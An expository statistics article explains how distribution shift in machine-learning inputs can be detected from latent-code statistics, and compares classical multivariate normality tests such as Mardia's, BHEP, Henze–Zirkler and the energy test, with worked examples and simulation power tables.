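# Detecting distribution shift from the statistics of latent codes, and the multivariate normality tests used for it

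## Latent codes, reference distributions and what a test can compare

Distribution-shift detection means checking whether the data a machine-learning model now receives differ, as a population, from its training data. One family of methods uses the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs. If the vectors for familiar data follow a known distribution, usually a Gaussian (normal) one, a departure from that distribution may indicate that the inputs have changed. How well this works depends on where the Gaussian came from and what the statistical test compares.

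Shifts often have ordinary causes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, and a temperature module that uses Celsius in a system built for Fahrenheit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input from a distribution other than the training distribution. Their example is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the values of the input features change, from semantic shift, in which the inputs include classes the model never learned.

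The model's confidence is a poor warning in either case. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The average probability it assigned to its predicted digit was 91 per cent.

### Codes, means and covariances

The encoder is the part of a network that maps an input $x$ to a vector $z = f(x)$ of $d$ numbers at some chosen layer. That vector is the input's latent code, also called an embedding, feature vector or representation. Codes are usually much shorter than inputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) reduced colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, to codes of 32 numbers. One of their encoders came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input into a code and rebuild the input from it. Because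 the codes are so much shorter, many inputs share a code, so the distribution of inputs could in principle shift without changing the distribution of codes. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that this is very unlikely unless somebody arranges it.

The codes of many inputs form a cloud in $d$-dimensional space, centred at its mean $\mu$. The diagonal entries of its $d \times d$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian, which is much of its appeal as a reference distribution. The simplest case is the isotropic Gaussian with mean zero, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When that variance is one, it is written $N(0, I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

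Whitening is the linear transformation that brings a cloud to mean zero and identity covariance:

$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z - \mu).$$

The Mahalanobis distance of a code from the mean is the length of the whitened vector, so its square is $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$. It measures deviation in each direction relative to the spread of familiar codes in that direction. If familiar codes have standard deviation 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a code 5 units from the mean along the first axis is only half a standard deviation away, while a code 1 unit from the mean along the second is ten standard deviations away.

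### Where a Gaussian reference comes from

A network's codes are not Gaussian by default, but some models are trained to make them so. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) returns a small Gaussian for each input instead of a point, and the training objective penalises departures from a fixed prior, usually $N(0, I)$, as in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025). A normalising flow is an invertible network that learns to map data to isotropic Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Other encoders are pushed towards a Gaussian by an extra loss term that compares each batch of codes with it. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use such a term, SIGReg, for image encoders that learn without labels. They argue that isotropic Gaussian codes minimise the expected error on later tasks that are not yet specified.

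A model trained to produce Gaussian codes may well fail to do so, so the training objective alone is not strong evidence that the codes are Gaussian. VAE training pulls the pooled codes towards the prior, but it can leave what *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes as holes, regions where the prior has high density and codes almost never land. *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2023) also describes pockets and clusters. For LeJEPA, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the effective number of dimensions the codes occupy was far below $d$ throughout training.

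A Gaussian reference can also be fitted after training, by estimating a mean and a covariance from an ordinary classifier's codes for its training data. A common version, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes, fits one Gaussian per class to the codes of the penultimate layer and scores new inputs by Mahalanobis distance. Fitting gets the centre and spread roughly right for familiar data, but it doesn't check whether the codes have a Gaussian shape, since even codes that lie on a ring have a mean and a covariance.

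An engineer may also assume the codes are Gaussian without saying so, for instance by whitening them and taking the alarm threshold for their squared length from a chi-squared table (the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussians). The table gives the correct threshold only if the codes are Gaussian. Setting the threshold on held-out familiar codes avoids the assumption, at least for false alarms.

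### Batches, single inputs and how to score a detector

A batch test produces one result for a whole set of inputs, while a single-input test produces one for each input. The level of either test is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power is the chance of an alarm when something has. A batch test with a level of 5 per cent, run once an hour on unchanged data, will raise a false alarm about once every twenty hours.

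Researchers usually compare single-input detectors by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. The digit classifier that gave noise a probability of 91 per cent still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it tended to give real digits even higher probabilities.

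In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) report a result more typical of a natural shift. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on another, and the accuracy of one network fell from 98 to 84 per cent. Mahalanobis distance on that network's codes, the best of six single-input scores, had an AUROC of 0.773, so an image from the training collection scored higher than one from the new collection almost a quarter of the time. A high score on one input is also ambiguous, because the input may be an anomaly from a sparse region of the training distribution rather than a sign of shift.

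### This Gaussian, some Gaussian, or the same distribution

Checking whether a batch of codes matches the reference can mean testing any of three hypotheses, and a test that works well for one can be useless for another.

A fixed-Gaussian test checks whether the codes follow one particular Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ given in advance. A shifted mean, a wider spread, a new correlation or a different shape would each violate this hypothesis. SIGReg is a statistic of this kind, with $N(0, I)$ as the given Gaussian.

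An any-Gaussian test checks whether the codes follow a Gaussian distribution with any mean and covariance, so only a non-Gaussian shape can violate its hypothesis. A two-sample test checks whether the new batch and a stored sample of reference codes come from the same distribution, which need not be Gaussian. Rabanser and colleagues frame shift detection as a two-sample test, as does *MAGDiff* (2023).

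The classical tests of multivariate normality are any-Gaussian tests because of how statisticians use them. *Are You All Normal?* (Chen and Genton, 2020) lists procedures that rest on normality, including t-tests, analysis of variance and discriminant analysis. A statistician who runs a t-test does not know the mean beforehand, because the test is about the mean, and needs assurance only about the distribution's shape. The natural null hypothesis is therefore the whole class of Gaussians.

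That choice constrains the test statistic. Multiply Gaussian vectors by an invertible matrix $A$, add a vector $b$, and the result is Gaussian again. Ebner and Henze (2020), in *Tests for multivariate normality*, conclude that any genuine statistic $T$ for this hypothesis should be affine invariant:

$$T(Az_1 + b, \ldots, Az_n + b) = T(z_1, \ldots, z_n).$$

Otherwise one could reject normality on a data set and then withdraw the objection after merely rotating it. The usual way to get invariance is to whiten the batch with its own sample mean $\bar z$ and sample covariance $S$,

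$$y_j = S^{-1/2}(z_j - \bar z),$$

and to compute the statistic from the inner products of the $y_j$. Under the null hypothesis its distribution then depends on neither $\mu$ nor $\Sigma$. This is convenient, since one simulation with standard Gaussian samples calibrates the test for every Gaussian of that dimension and sample size, as in *Tests for multivariate normality based on canonical correlations* (2011).

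Because of the same property, the test cannot detect a shift from one Gaussian distribution to another. Let familiar codes $z$ follow $N(\mu_0, \Sigma_0)$ and let the shift move them to $N(\mu_1, \Sigma_1)$. The shifted codes have the distribution of $Az + b$ for a suitable $A$ and $b$, so the distribution of the statistic $T$ is unchanged and the chance of an alarm still equals the level. This holds for any batch size and a shift of any magnitude. Even if the codes are not Gaussian, any shift that amounts to an invertible affine map of them leaves the distribution of $T$ unchanged.

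In the whitening step, subtracting the batch's own mean removes any change in mean, and multiplying by the inverse square root of the batch's own covariance removes any change in covariance. Mahalanobis distance uses almost the same formula, so the two are easy to confuse in a code review, but it keeps both changes because it takes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the reference data.

An any-Gaussian test can still detect changes of shape, such as a new cluster or heavier tails. It may also detect a batch that mixes familiar and shifted codes, because a mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian, but the two must be well apart for the difference to show. Little can be concluded if the test does not reject. Ebner and Henze stress that non-rejection never confirms normality, and even confirmed normality would not show that the mean and covariance are unchanged.

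### An example in 32 dimensions

Suppose the codes have dimension $d = 32$ and reference distribution $N(0, I)$. A shift adds 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, to every coordinate, and a batch of $n = 200$ shifted inputs arrives.

A simple fixed-Gaussian statistic is $n\|\bar z\|^2$, the batch size times the squared length of the batch mean. Without the shift, each coordinate of $\sqrt{n}\,\bar z$ is a standard Gaussian, so the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 32 degrees of freedom, which has mean 32, standard deviation 8 and an upper 5 per cent point of about 46. With the shift, each coordinate of $\sqrt{n}\,\bar z$ has mean $\sqrt{200} \times 0.1 \approx 1.41$, so its expected square rises from 1 to $1 + 2 = 3$. The statistic then has mean 96, and more than 99 batches in 100 exceed the 5 per cent threshold. The test is this sensitive because it pools all 32 coordinates.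 A test on one coordinate alone, at the same level, would catch the shift less than a third of the time.

An any-Gaussian test on the same 200 codes has power 5 per cent. With 200,000 codes it would still have power 5 per cent.

A two-sample test falls in between, and where it falls depends on the size of the reference sample. Suppose for simplicity that the covariance is still known to be the identity and that the test compares the two means. With 200 reference codes, the analogous statistic has expectation 64 under the shift, and the power is about 90 per cent. With 10,000 reference codes, the expectation is 95, and the test has almost as much power as the one against the fixed Gaussian.

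In return, the two-sample test does not require the nominal Gaussian to have the right mean. If familiar codes have mean 0.05 in every coordinate and the reference has mean zero, the fixed-Gaussian statistic has expectation 48 on unchanged data, and roughly half of all batches set off a false alarm. The holes and missing dimensions in codes that were supposed to be Gaussian matter in practice because a large batch makes the test sensitive to errors in the reference as well as to the shift.

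The statistic above also tests only the mean. Its expectation is the sum of the coordinates' variances plus the contribution of any change in mean, so it would stay at 32 if the coordinates became strongly correlated while each kept mean zero and variance one. Codes can depart from a fixed Gaussian in many ways, and each statistic is good at detecting some of them.

With one code instead of 200, the shift raises the expected squared length from 32 to 32.32, against a standard deviation of 8. The chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 5 per cent to about 5.5, and the AUROC of the squared length is about 0.51. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score beats the likelihood ratio, which is the density of OOD inputs divided by that of familiar ones. If only the code is available, the ratio here increases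 with the sum of the 32 coordinates, and even this best score has an AUROC of only about 0.66. Using it would also require knowing the direction of the shift in advance. An any-Gaussian test cannot be used on a single code, because the sample covariance in 32 dimensions cannot be inverted with fewer than 33 codes.

Real shifts are more complicated, but they are also easier to detect with larger batches. Rabanser and colleagues tested for simulated image shifts using 32-dimensional codes from a trained autoencoder, with a separate two-sample test on each coordinate and an overall significance level of 5 per cent. They detected 18 per cent of the shifts from 10 images, 38 per cent from 100 and 69 per cent from 10,000.

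The weakness of the single code can also be described geometrically. The squared length of a code from $N(0, I)$ has expectation $d$, and the length concentrates near $\sqrt{d}$ with a standard deviation of about 0.7 that barely depends on $d$. Typical lengths are therefore around 5.7 for $d = 32$ and 22.6 for $d = 512$. Das and Chaudhari describe the codes as lying on a thin shell, and they state that a vector is isotropic Gaussian exactly when its length follows the chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, its direction is uniform on the sphere, and the two are independent.

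The density of $N(0, I)$ is highest at the origin, yet almost no codes fall near it, so a code that is much too short is as suspicious as one that is much too long. In the example, the shift moves the typical length from 5.66 to 5.69, a small fraction of the shell's thickness. Length also carries no information about direction, so a batch of codes that all pointed the same way, with lengths near 5.7, would pass any test based on length alone.

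## The classical tests of multivariate normality

Nearly all the classical tests whiten the batch's codes and compute some feature of the whitened codes $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ whose behaviour under a Gaussian is known. The covariance used for whitening has divisor $n$, so the squared lengths of the whitened codes always add up to $nd$, which Dörr, Ebner and Henze (2020) use in a proof in *Testing multivariate normality by zeros of the harmonic oscillator*. Since the average squared length is always $d$, a test has to use higher powers of the codes, their directions, or their whole distribution.

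### Mardia's skewness and kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a one-dimensional distribution is, through the average cube of the standardised values. Kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are, through the average fourth power. Kanti Mardia extended both to $d$ dimensions in 1970:

$$b_1 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n}(y_j^\top y_k)^3, \qquad b_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|y_j\|^4.$$

In one dimension, $b_1$ is the square of the ordinary skewness. In $d$ dimensions, multiplying out the cube turns $b_1$ into a sum of squared batch averages, each taken over a product of three coordinates. There are $d(d+1)(d+2)/6$ different products, and under normality they all average roughly zero. For large $n$, $nb_1/6$ then follows a chi-squared distribution with that same number of degrees of freedom. The test rejects normality when $b_1$ is large.

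Under normality, $b_2$ is approximately Gaussian for large $n$, with mean $d(d+2)$ and variance $8d(d+2)/n$. A value well above the mean suggests heavy tails, and a value well below it suggests light tails, so the kurtosis test is usually two-sided.

These large-sample formulas can be very inaccurate for small batches. In five dimensions with 20 codes, the formula gives 41.2 as the upper 5 per cent point of $b_2$. Ebner and Henze simulated 100,000 Gaussian batches and found 35.35, so anyone using the formula would hardly ever detect heavy tails. With 100 codes, the formula gives 37.8 and the simulation gives 36.9.

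Both measures can also match their Gaussian values when the distribution is not Gaussian. The population version of $b_1$ is $E[(x^\top x')^3]$, where $x$ and $x'$ are independent whitened codes. If the distribution is symmetric about its centre, replacing $x$ by $-x$ flips the sign of the cube without changing the distribution, so the expectation must be zero. It is therefore zero for every elliptical distribution (one whose whitened codes have uniformly random directions, independent of their lengths) for which it exists. It is also zero for strongly non-Gaussian distributions such as two equal clusters on either side of the mean.

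Kurtosis depends only on the lengths of the codes. Codes can have exactly the Gaussian distribution of lengths and still all lie on the coordinate axes, with each of the $2d$ half-axes equally likely. Their covariance is then the identity, their population skewness is zero and their population kurtosis is $d(d+2)$. Both of Mardia's measures equal their Gaussian values, although a plot of the codes would show spikes along the axes instead of a cloud.

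### A heavy-tailed example in ten dimensions

Dividing a Gaussian vector by a random scale shared by all its coordinates gives a multivariate $t$-distribution. Occasionally the scale is small, which makes the whole vector unusually long. The number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$, controls how often this happens, and as $\nu$ grows the distribution approaches a Gaussian. With $d = 10$ and $\nu = 10$, the departure from normality is fairly mild.

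The distribution is elliptical, so its population skewness is 0. Its population kurtosis is

$$d(d+2)\,\frac{\nu-2}{\nu-4} = 120 \times \frac{8}{6} = 160,$$

against 120 for a Gaussian. The standard error of $b_2$ for a Gaussian batch of 200 codes is $\sqrt{8 \times 120/200} \approx 2.2$, so the gap of 40 is about 18 standard errors.

A real batch will usually show a smaller gap, for two reasons. Rare, very long codes contribute much of the average of 160, and most batches of 200 contain too few of them. Whitening also shrinks the long codes in a batch, because each one inflates the covariance used to standardise it. A code with squared length $q$ relative to the other codes has a squared length of roughly $q/(1+q/n)$ after whitening. For $q = 50$, about the largest value to expect among 200 codes from this distribution, the result is 40. A rough expansion puts the average sample kurtosis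 nearer 145 than 160. That is still more than ten standard errors above 120, so the kurtosis test should easily reject normality.

The skewness test does something less obvious. For elliptical distributions with finite sixth moments, Ebner and Henze give the large-sample distribution of $nb_1$ as

$$\alpha_1\,\chi^2_d + \alpha_2\,\chi^2_{d(d-1)(d+4)/6},$$

where the two chi-squared variables are independent and both weights equal 6 for a Gaussian. For the $t$-distribution in this example, the formulas for the weights give $\alpha_1 = 52$ and $\alpha_2 = 16$. The statistic then averages about 3,880, while the 5 per cent threshold is about 1,530. In large batches the skewness test therefore rejects almost every time, even though the population skewness is exactly zero! Heavy tails make the averages of triple products much noisier than they would be under a Gaussian, and the test cannot distinguish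 that noise from a genuine asymmetry.

This is why Ebner and Henze object to the common habit of treating a rejection by Mardia's skewness test as evidence that the data are skewed. The zero also means that the test is not consistent, since its power does not tend to 1 against every fixed non-Gaussian distribution as the batch grows. For the $t$-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom in two dimensions, the same formula implies that the power levels off at about 62 per cent. In ten dimensions it also levels off below 1, but too close to 1 for the difference to be noticeable.

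For elliptical distributions with light tails, the weights fall below 6 and the statistic is smaller than under normality, so the test rejects less often than its nominal rate of 5 per cent.

### Tests on the characteristic function

The characteristic function of a random vector $x$ is $\varphi(t) = E[\exp(it^\top x)]$, defined for every vector $t$ of $d$ frequencies. It determines the distribution completely, and for $N(0, I)$ it equals $\exp(-\|t\|^2/2)$. A natural test compares this with the empirical version,

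$$\varphi_n(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(it^\top y_j).$$

Epps and Pulley proposed such a test for one dimension in 1983, and Baringhaus, Henze and Zirkler extended it to many. The result goes by the initials BHEP:

$$\mathrm{BHEP}_\beta = n\int \left|\varphi_n(t) - e^{-\|t\|^2/2}\right|^2 w_\beta(t)\,dt.$$

The weight $w_\beta$ is the density of $N(0, \beta^2 I)$, so $\beta$ controls how much the high frequencies count. With this choice of weight the integral has a closed form:

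$$\mathrm{BHEP}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n} e^{-\beta^2\|y_j-y_k\|^2/2} \;-\; \frac{2}{(1+\beta^2)^{d/2}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\beta^2\|y_j\|^2/(2(1+\beta^2))} \;+\; \frac{n}{(1+2\beta^2)^{d/2}}.$$

The double sum measures how close the codes lie to one another, the single sum measures how close they lie to draws from a standard Gaussian, and the last term measures how close such draws lie to one another. Computation time grows with the square of the batch size, which is manageable for a few thousand codes. In one dimension with $\beta = 1$, the statistic is a version of the Epps–Pulley statistic. SIGReg applies a statistic of the same type to one-dimensional projections of codes, without whitening them.

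Under normality, the BHEP statistic converges to a weighted sum of independent squared standard Gaussians. The weights are the eigenvalues of an integral equation. Ebner and Henze's *Rejoinder* (2020) confirms that nobody had yet solved this equation explicitly, so in practice the threshold comes from simulation. In two dimensions with $\beta = 1$, the 5 per cent threshold is 0.54 for 20 codes and 0.56 for 100.

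That near-constancy also explains why BHEP is consistent. If the codes are not Gaussian, their characteristic function differs from the Gaussian one over some range of frequencies. The weight is positive everywhere, so the integral converges to a positive number, and BHEP, which is $n$ times the integral, grows in proportion to the batch size. The threshold barely changes, so the statistic eventually exceeds it. The amount of data needed depends on the size of the integral, and for codes with hundreds of dimensions it may be far more than is available.

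The choice of $\beta$ affects which departures the test detects quickly. As $\beta$ tends to zero, the suitably rescaled BHEP statistic approaches a combination of two skewness measures, one of them Mardia's. As $\beta$ tends to infinity, the statistic depends only on the lengths $\|y_j\|$. The test is consistent for any fixed $\beta$ between these extremes, but not in either limit.

Henze and Zirkler let $\beta$ depend on the batch size and the dimension:

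$$\beta_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(\frac{(2d+1)\,n}{4}\right)^{1/(d+4)}.$$

This comes from a second way of writing the statistic. Up to a constant factor, BHEP is also the integrated squared difference between two densities. One is a kernel density estimate, which places a Gaussian bump of width $h = 1/(\beta\sqrt{2})$ on every whitened code, and the other is a standard Gaussian blurred with a Gaussian of the same width. Henze and Zirkler chose the width that minimises the expected error of the estimate when the true density is Gaussian. For $d = 2$ and $n = 100$, their formula gives $\beta = 1.58$ and $h = 0.45$.

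The Henze–Zirkler test is also consistent, but because its width shrinks as the batch grows, its power falls to its significance level against departures from normality that shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. BHEP with a fixed $\beta$ retains some power against them.

Recommendations for choosing $\beta$ conflict. Tenreiro (2009) ran a large simulation study and recommended $\beta = \sqrt{2}/(1.376 + 0.075d)$ when nothing is known about the tails. According to Ebner and Henze, he also found that the Henze–Zirkler choice was best for long-tailed or moderately skewed distributions and very poor for short-tailed ones. Ebner and Henze's own two-dimensional simulations suggest the opposite. Against independent uniform coordinates, which are short-tailed, Henze–Zirkler detected 68 per cent of batches of 50 codes, while BHEP with Tenreiro's $\beta$ detected 54 per cent. Against a $t$-distribution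 with 5 degrees of freedom, with batches of 100 codes, Henze–Zirkler detected 66 per cent and BHEP with Tenreiro's $\beta$ detected 76 per cent. Choosing $\beta$ by a rule of thumb about tails is unwise without checking it at the dimension and batch size in question.

### The energy test

Szekely and Rizzo (2005), in *A new test for multivariate normality*, replaced waves with plain distances. For independent random vectors $X, X'$ from one distribution and $Y, Y'$ from another, the squared energy distance is

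$$D^2 = 2E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If they differ, points from different distributions are on average further apart than points from the same one, in the sense that the first term exceeds the sum of the other two.

To test normality, one takes the whitened codes as the first distribution and $N(0, I)$ as the second. With $\tilde y_j = \sqrt{n/(n-1)}\,y_j$ and independent standard Gaussian vectors $N$ and $N'$, the statistic is

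$$\mathcal{E}_n = n\left(\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}E\|\tilde y_j - N\| - E\|N-N'\| - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n}\|\tilde y_j-\tilde y_k\|\right).$$

The first expectation is over $N$ only and depends only on the length of $\tilde y_j$. The second is a constant, $2\,\Gamma((d+1)/2)/\Gamma(d/2)$, which is 1.77 in two dimensions and 4.36 in ten. The test rejects normality when the statistic exceeds a threshold found by simulation, which is 0.97 for 100 codes in two dimensions and 1.28 in five.

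The energy test is affine invariant and consistent against every fixed alternative, and Szekely and Rizzo report that it is especially sensitive to heavy tails. Like the BHEP statistic, energy distance can be written as a weighted integral of the squared difference between characteristic functions. Its weight is proportional to $\|t\|^{-(d+1)}$, which heavily emphasizes low frequencies and has no parameter $\beta$ to choose. In the *Rejoinder*, Ebner and Henze credit María Dolores Jiménez-Gamero with observing that the energy statistic belongs to the BHEP class.

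Both statistics still make sense if one standardises with the reference mean and covariance instead of whitening by the batch, and they then become fixed-Gaussian tests. Their thresholds have to be simulated again, because whitening by the batch removes much of the random variation that the unwhitened statistics retain.

### Tests assembled from single coordinates

The most popular normality test in one dimension is that of Shapiro and Wilk. It sorts the sample and computes

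$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value and the weights $a_i$ come from the values one would expect in a sorted Gaussian sample. $W$ is roughly the squared correlation between the sorted data and those expected values. It is close to 1 for Gaussian data, and the test rejects when it is too small.

Royston's test applies this to each original coordinate of the codes, without whitening. It converts the $d$ values of $W$ into scores $r_i$ that each follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom under normality, and adds them up. If the coordinates were independent, the sum would have $d$ degrees of freedom. Correlated coordinates partly repeat one another, so Royston rescales the sum to

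$$H = \frac{e}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i, \qquad e = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)\bar c},$$

where $\bar c$ is the estimated average correlation between the scores, and compares $H$ with a chi-squared distribution with $e$ degrees of freedom. The generalised Shapiro–Wilk test of Villasenor Alva and González Estrada (2009) whitens the batch first, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and simply averages the $d$ values of $W$. Its threshold comes from a normal approximation to the logarithm of 1 minus the average. Kim and Park (2018) average Anderson–Darling statistics in the same way.

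The Doornik–Hansen test also works coordinate by coordinate. It standardises the codes, removes their correlations, and computes the ordinary skewness and kurtosis of each coordinate. It then transforms these $2d$ numbers so that, under normality, each is close to a standard Gaussian even in small samples, and the sum of their squares is approximately chi-squared with $2d$ degrees of freedom. In ten dimensions the test uses 10 measures of skewness, whereas Mardia's test combines 220 averages of triple products.

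None of these tests is affine invariant. This is a defect when the axes of the latent space are arbitrary, but it can be an advantage when a fault affects a single unit of the network.

A bigger problem is that every coordinate can be Gaussian when the vector is not. For example, suppose we replace both coordinates of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian with their absolute values, then give them one shared random sign. Each coordinate is still standard Gaussian, but two of the four quadrants are now empty. Royston's test cannot detect this because it looks for non-normality in the individual coordinates. Ebner and Henze appear to include this distribution in their simulations. Their description gives each coordinate its own sign, but that would restore the Gaussian, and the detection rates they report fit a shared sign. With 100 codes per batch, BHEP detected the distribution in 74 per cent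 of batches and Henze–Zirkler in 95 per cent.

Joenssen and Vogel (2014) compared 15 tests available in R and concluded that multivariate tests are clearly worth using instead of one-dimensional tests on each coordinate. Some multivariate tests detected departures from normality that were not visible in the individual coordinates, and they were also more powerful than the one-dimensional tests when the departures were visible there.

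### Tests on the squared radii

If the codes are Gaussian, the squared radii $\|y_j\|^2$ of the whitened codes approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For a finite batch, $\|y_j\|^2/(n-1)$ exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters $d/2$ and $(n-d-1)/2$. The radii are not quite independent, since their squares add up to $nd$.

Several tests compare the squared radii with the chi-squared distribution. One divides the line into $r$ intervals that are equally probable under this distribution, counts the squared radii in each, and measures how far the counts are from $n/r$. Another plots the sorted squared radii against chi-squared quantiles, which should give a nearly straight line, and computes a statistic from the deviation. Ebner and Henze list half a dozen such proposals, many of which came without any theory for their behaviour. Mardia's kurtosis,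 which is the mean of the fourth powers of the radii, also belongs to this group.

Radial tests suit heavy-tailed elliptical distributions, whose only departure from normality is in the radii. They also reduce each code, whatever its dimension, to one number, which is easy to plot and inspect. But they can miss departures in the directions, as with the codes on the coordinate axes, whose radii are distributed exactly as a Gaussian's.

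### How often the tests detect a departure

Ebner and Henze ran the most extensive recent comparison. They simulated batches of 20, 50 and 100 vectors in 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from 32 non-Gaussian distributions, with one Gaussian as a control, and applied 19 tests at the 5 per cent significance level. They estimated almost every detection rate from 10,000 batches, so its standard error is at most half a percentage point. They did not include Royston's test, the Doornik–Hansen test or the generalised Shapiro–Wilk test.

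The table gives their detection rates in per cent for batches of 100 codes, with $\beta = 1$ for BHEP.

| Distribution | $d$ | BHEP | Henze–Zirkler | Energy | Mardia skewness | Mardia kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$, 10 degrees of freedom | 2 | 26 | 20 | 27 | 33 | 57 |
| | 3 | 37 | 28 | 43 | 44 | 73 |
| | 5 | 54 | 43 | 69 | 73 | 92 |
| Two clusters, 50:50 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 2 | 0 |
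| | 3 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 2 | 0 |
| Two clusters, 90:10 | 2 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 69 |
| | 3 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Independent uniform coordinates | 2 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of correlations +0.2 and −0.2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The clusters are standard Gaussians whose means differ by 3 in every coordinate. The 90:10 mixture is the study's closest match to a batch in which a minority of inputs has shifted. All five tests detected it well with 100 codes, but it was harder to detect in smaller batches. In two dimensions, BHEP detected it in 83 per cent of batches of 50 but only 38 per cent of batches of 20, which contain an average of two codes from the smaller cluster.

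The equal clusters and the uniform coordinates are symmetric about their centres, which is why Mardia's skewness test fails to detect them. The zeros for the kurtosis test look like the result of a one-sided version that rejects only for high values. Both distributions have lighter tails than a Gaussian. For uniform coordinates in two dimensions, the population kurtosis is 5.6, which at $n = 100$ is three standard errors below the Gaussian value of 8, so a two-sided test should detect the difference quite often. Ebner and Henze describe the test as two-sided, but they list only upper critical values.

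Power against the $t$-distribution rises with the dimension. The same pattern appears across much of the study, and Ebner and Henze find it counterintuitive because high dimensions usually make statistics harder. A likely explanation is that the random scale of a $t$-distribution affects all coordinates at once, so each added coordinate gives more information about it. When only one coordinate departs from normality, extra dimensions make the departure harder to detect. With one exponential coordinate among Gaussian ones and 20 codes, the energy test's power fell from 52 per cent in two dimensions to 36 per cent in three. The codes of a neural network could follow either pattern, depending on whether a shift moves most of the coordinates or only a few.

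The last distribution in the table mixes two Gaussians with opposite correlations in equal parts. The correlations cancel, every coordinate is exactly Gaussian, and none of the five tests has power much above its false-alarm rate. A test by Henze, Jiménez-Gamero and Meintanis, which combines the characteristic function with the moment generating function (the average of $e^{t^\top y}$), detected the mixture in 17 per cent of batches in two dimensions and 36 per cent in three. It also had the best overall power in the study. Its formula includes a fourfold sum over the batch, so 100 codes require 100 million terms, and Ebner and Henze used 1,000 batches for it instead of 10,000.

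For ordinary use, Ebner and Henze recommend the Henze–Zirkler test, the energy test or a variant of the test by Dörr and colleagues, because these are fast and have no glaring weakness. Mecklin and Mundfrom (2005) compared 13 tests and also recommended Henze–Zirkler for anyone who wants a single procedure. Ebner and Henze's results cover only five dimensions or fewer, so they help in choosing a test for small codes but provide little evidence about codes with 512 coordinates.

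### Why no test wins everywhere

No test is good against every departure from the hypothesis, as Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*. A distribution can depart from the hypothesis in infinitely many independent directions, but the power of any test is nearly constant over all departures of a given size, except for those in a finite-dimensional set of directions. Choosing a test therefore also means choosing a limited set of departures that it will detect well.

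The limiting null distribution of the BHEP statistic is $\sum_j \lambda_j N_j^2$, where the $N_j$ are independent standard Gaussians and each $\lambda_j$ is the weight on one direction of departure from normality. The $\lambda_j$ have a finite sum, so all but a few must be tiny, and a modest departure in a direction with a tiny $\lambda_j$ hardly changes the statistic.

Janssen's result is compatible with consistency. A consistent test will detect any fixed non-Gaussian distribution once the batch is large enough. Janssen's result covers all departures of a given size at once, and any batch, however large, is too small to detect most of them.

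Two tests in the simulations illustrate the trade-off. One of the two tests by Manzotti and Quiroz uses only the directions of the whitened codes, while Mardia's kurtosis uses only their lengths. With 100 codes in two dimensions, the Manzotti and Quiroz test detected the shared-sign distribution in every batch and the $t$-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom in 6 per cent of batches. Mardia's kurtosis detected them in 27 and 57 per cent of batches, respectively.

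The power reported for a new test depends on which alternatives were simulated. *An Effective Multivariate Normality Test via Hessians of Empirical Cumulant Generating Functions* (2023) reports that its test did best for many distributions in a comparison that included the energy test, Henze–Zirkler and Mardia's tests. *Testing normality in any dimension by Fourier methods* (2020) reports competitive power against nearly all the alternatives it tried, but extremely low power against the uniform distribution.

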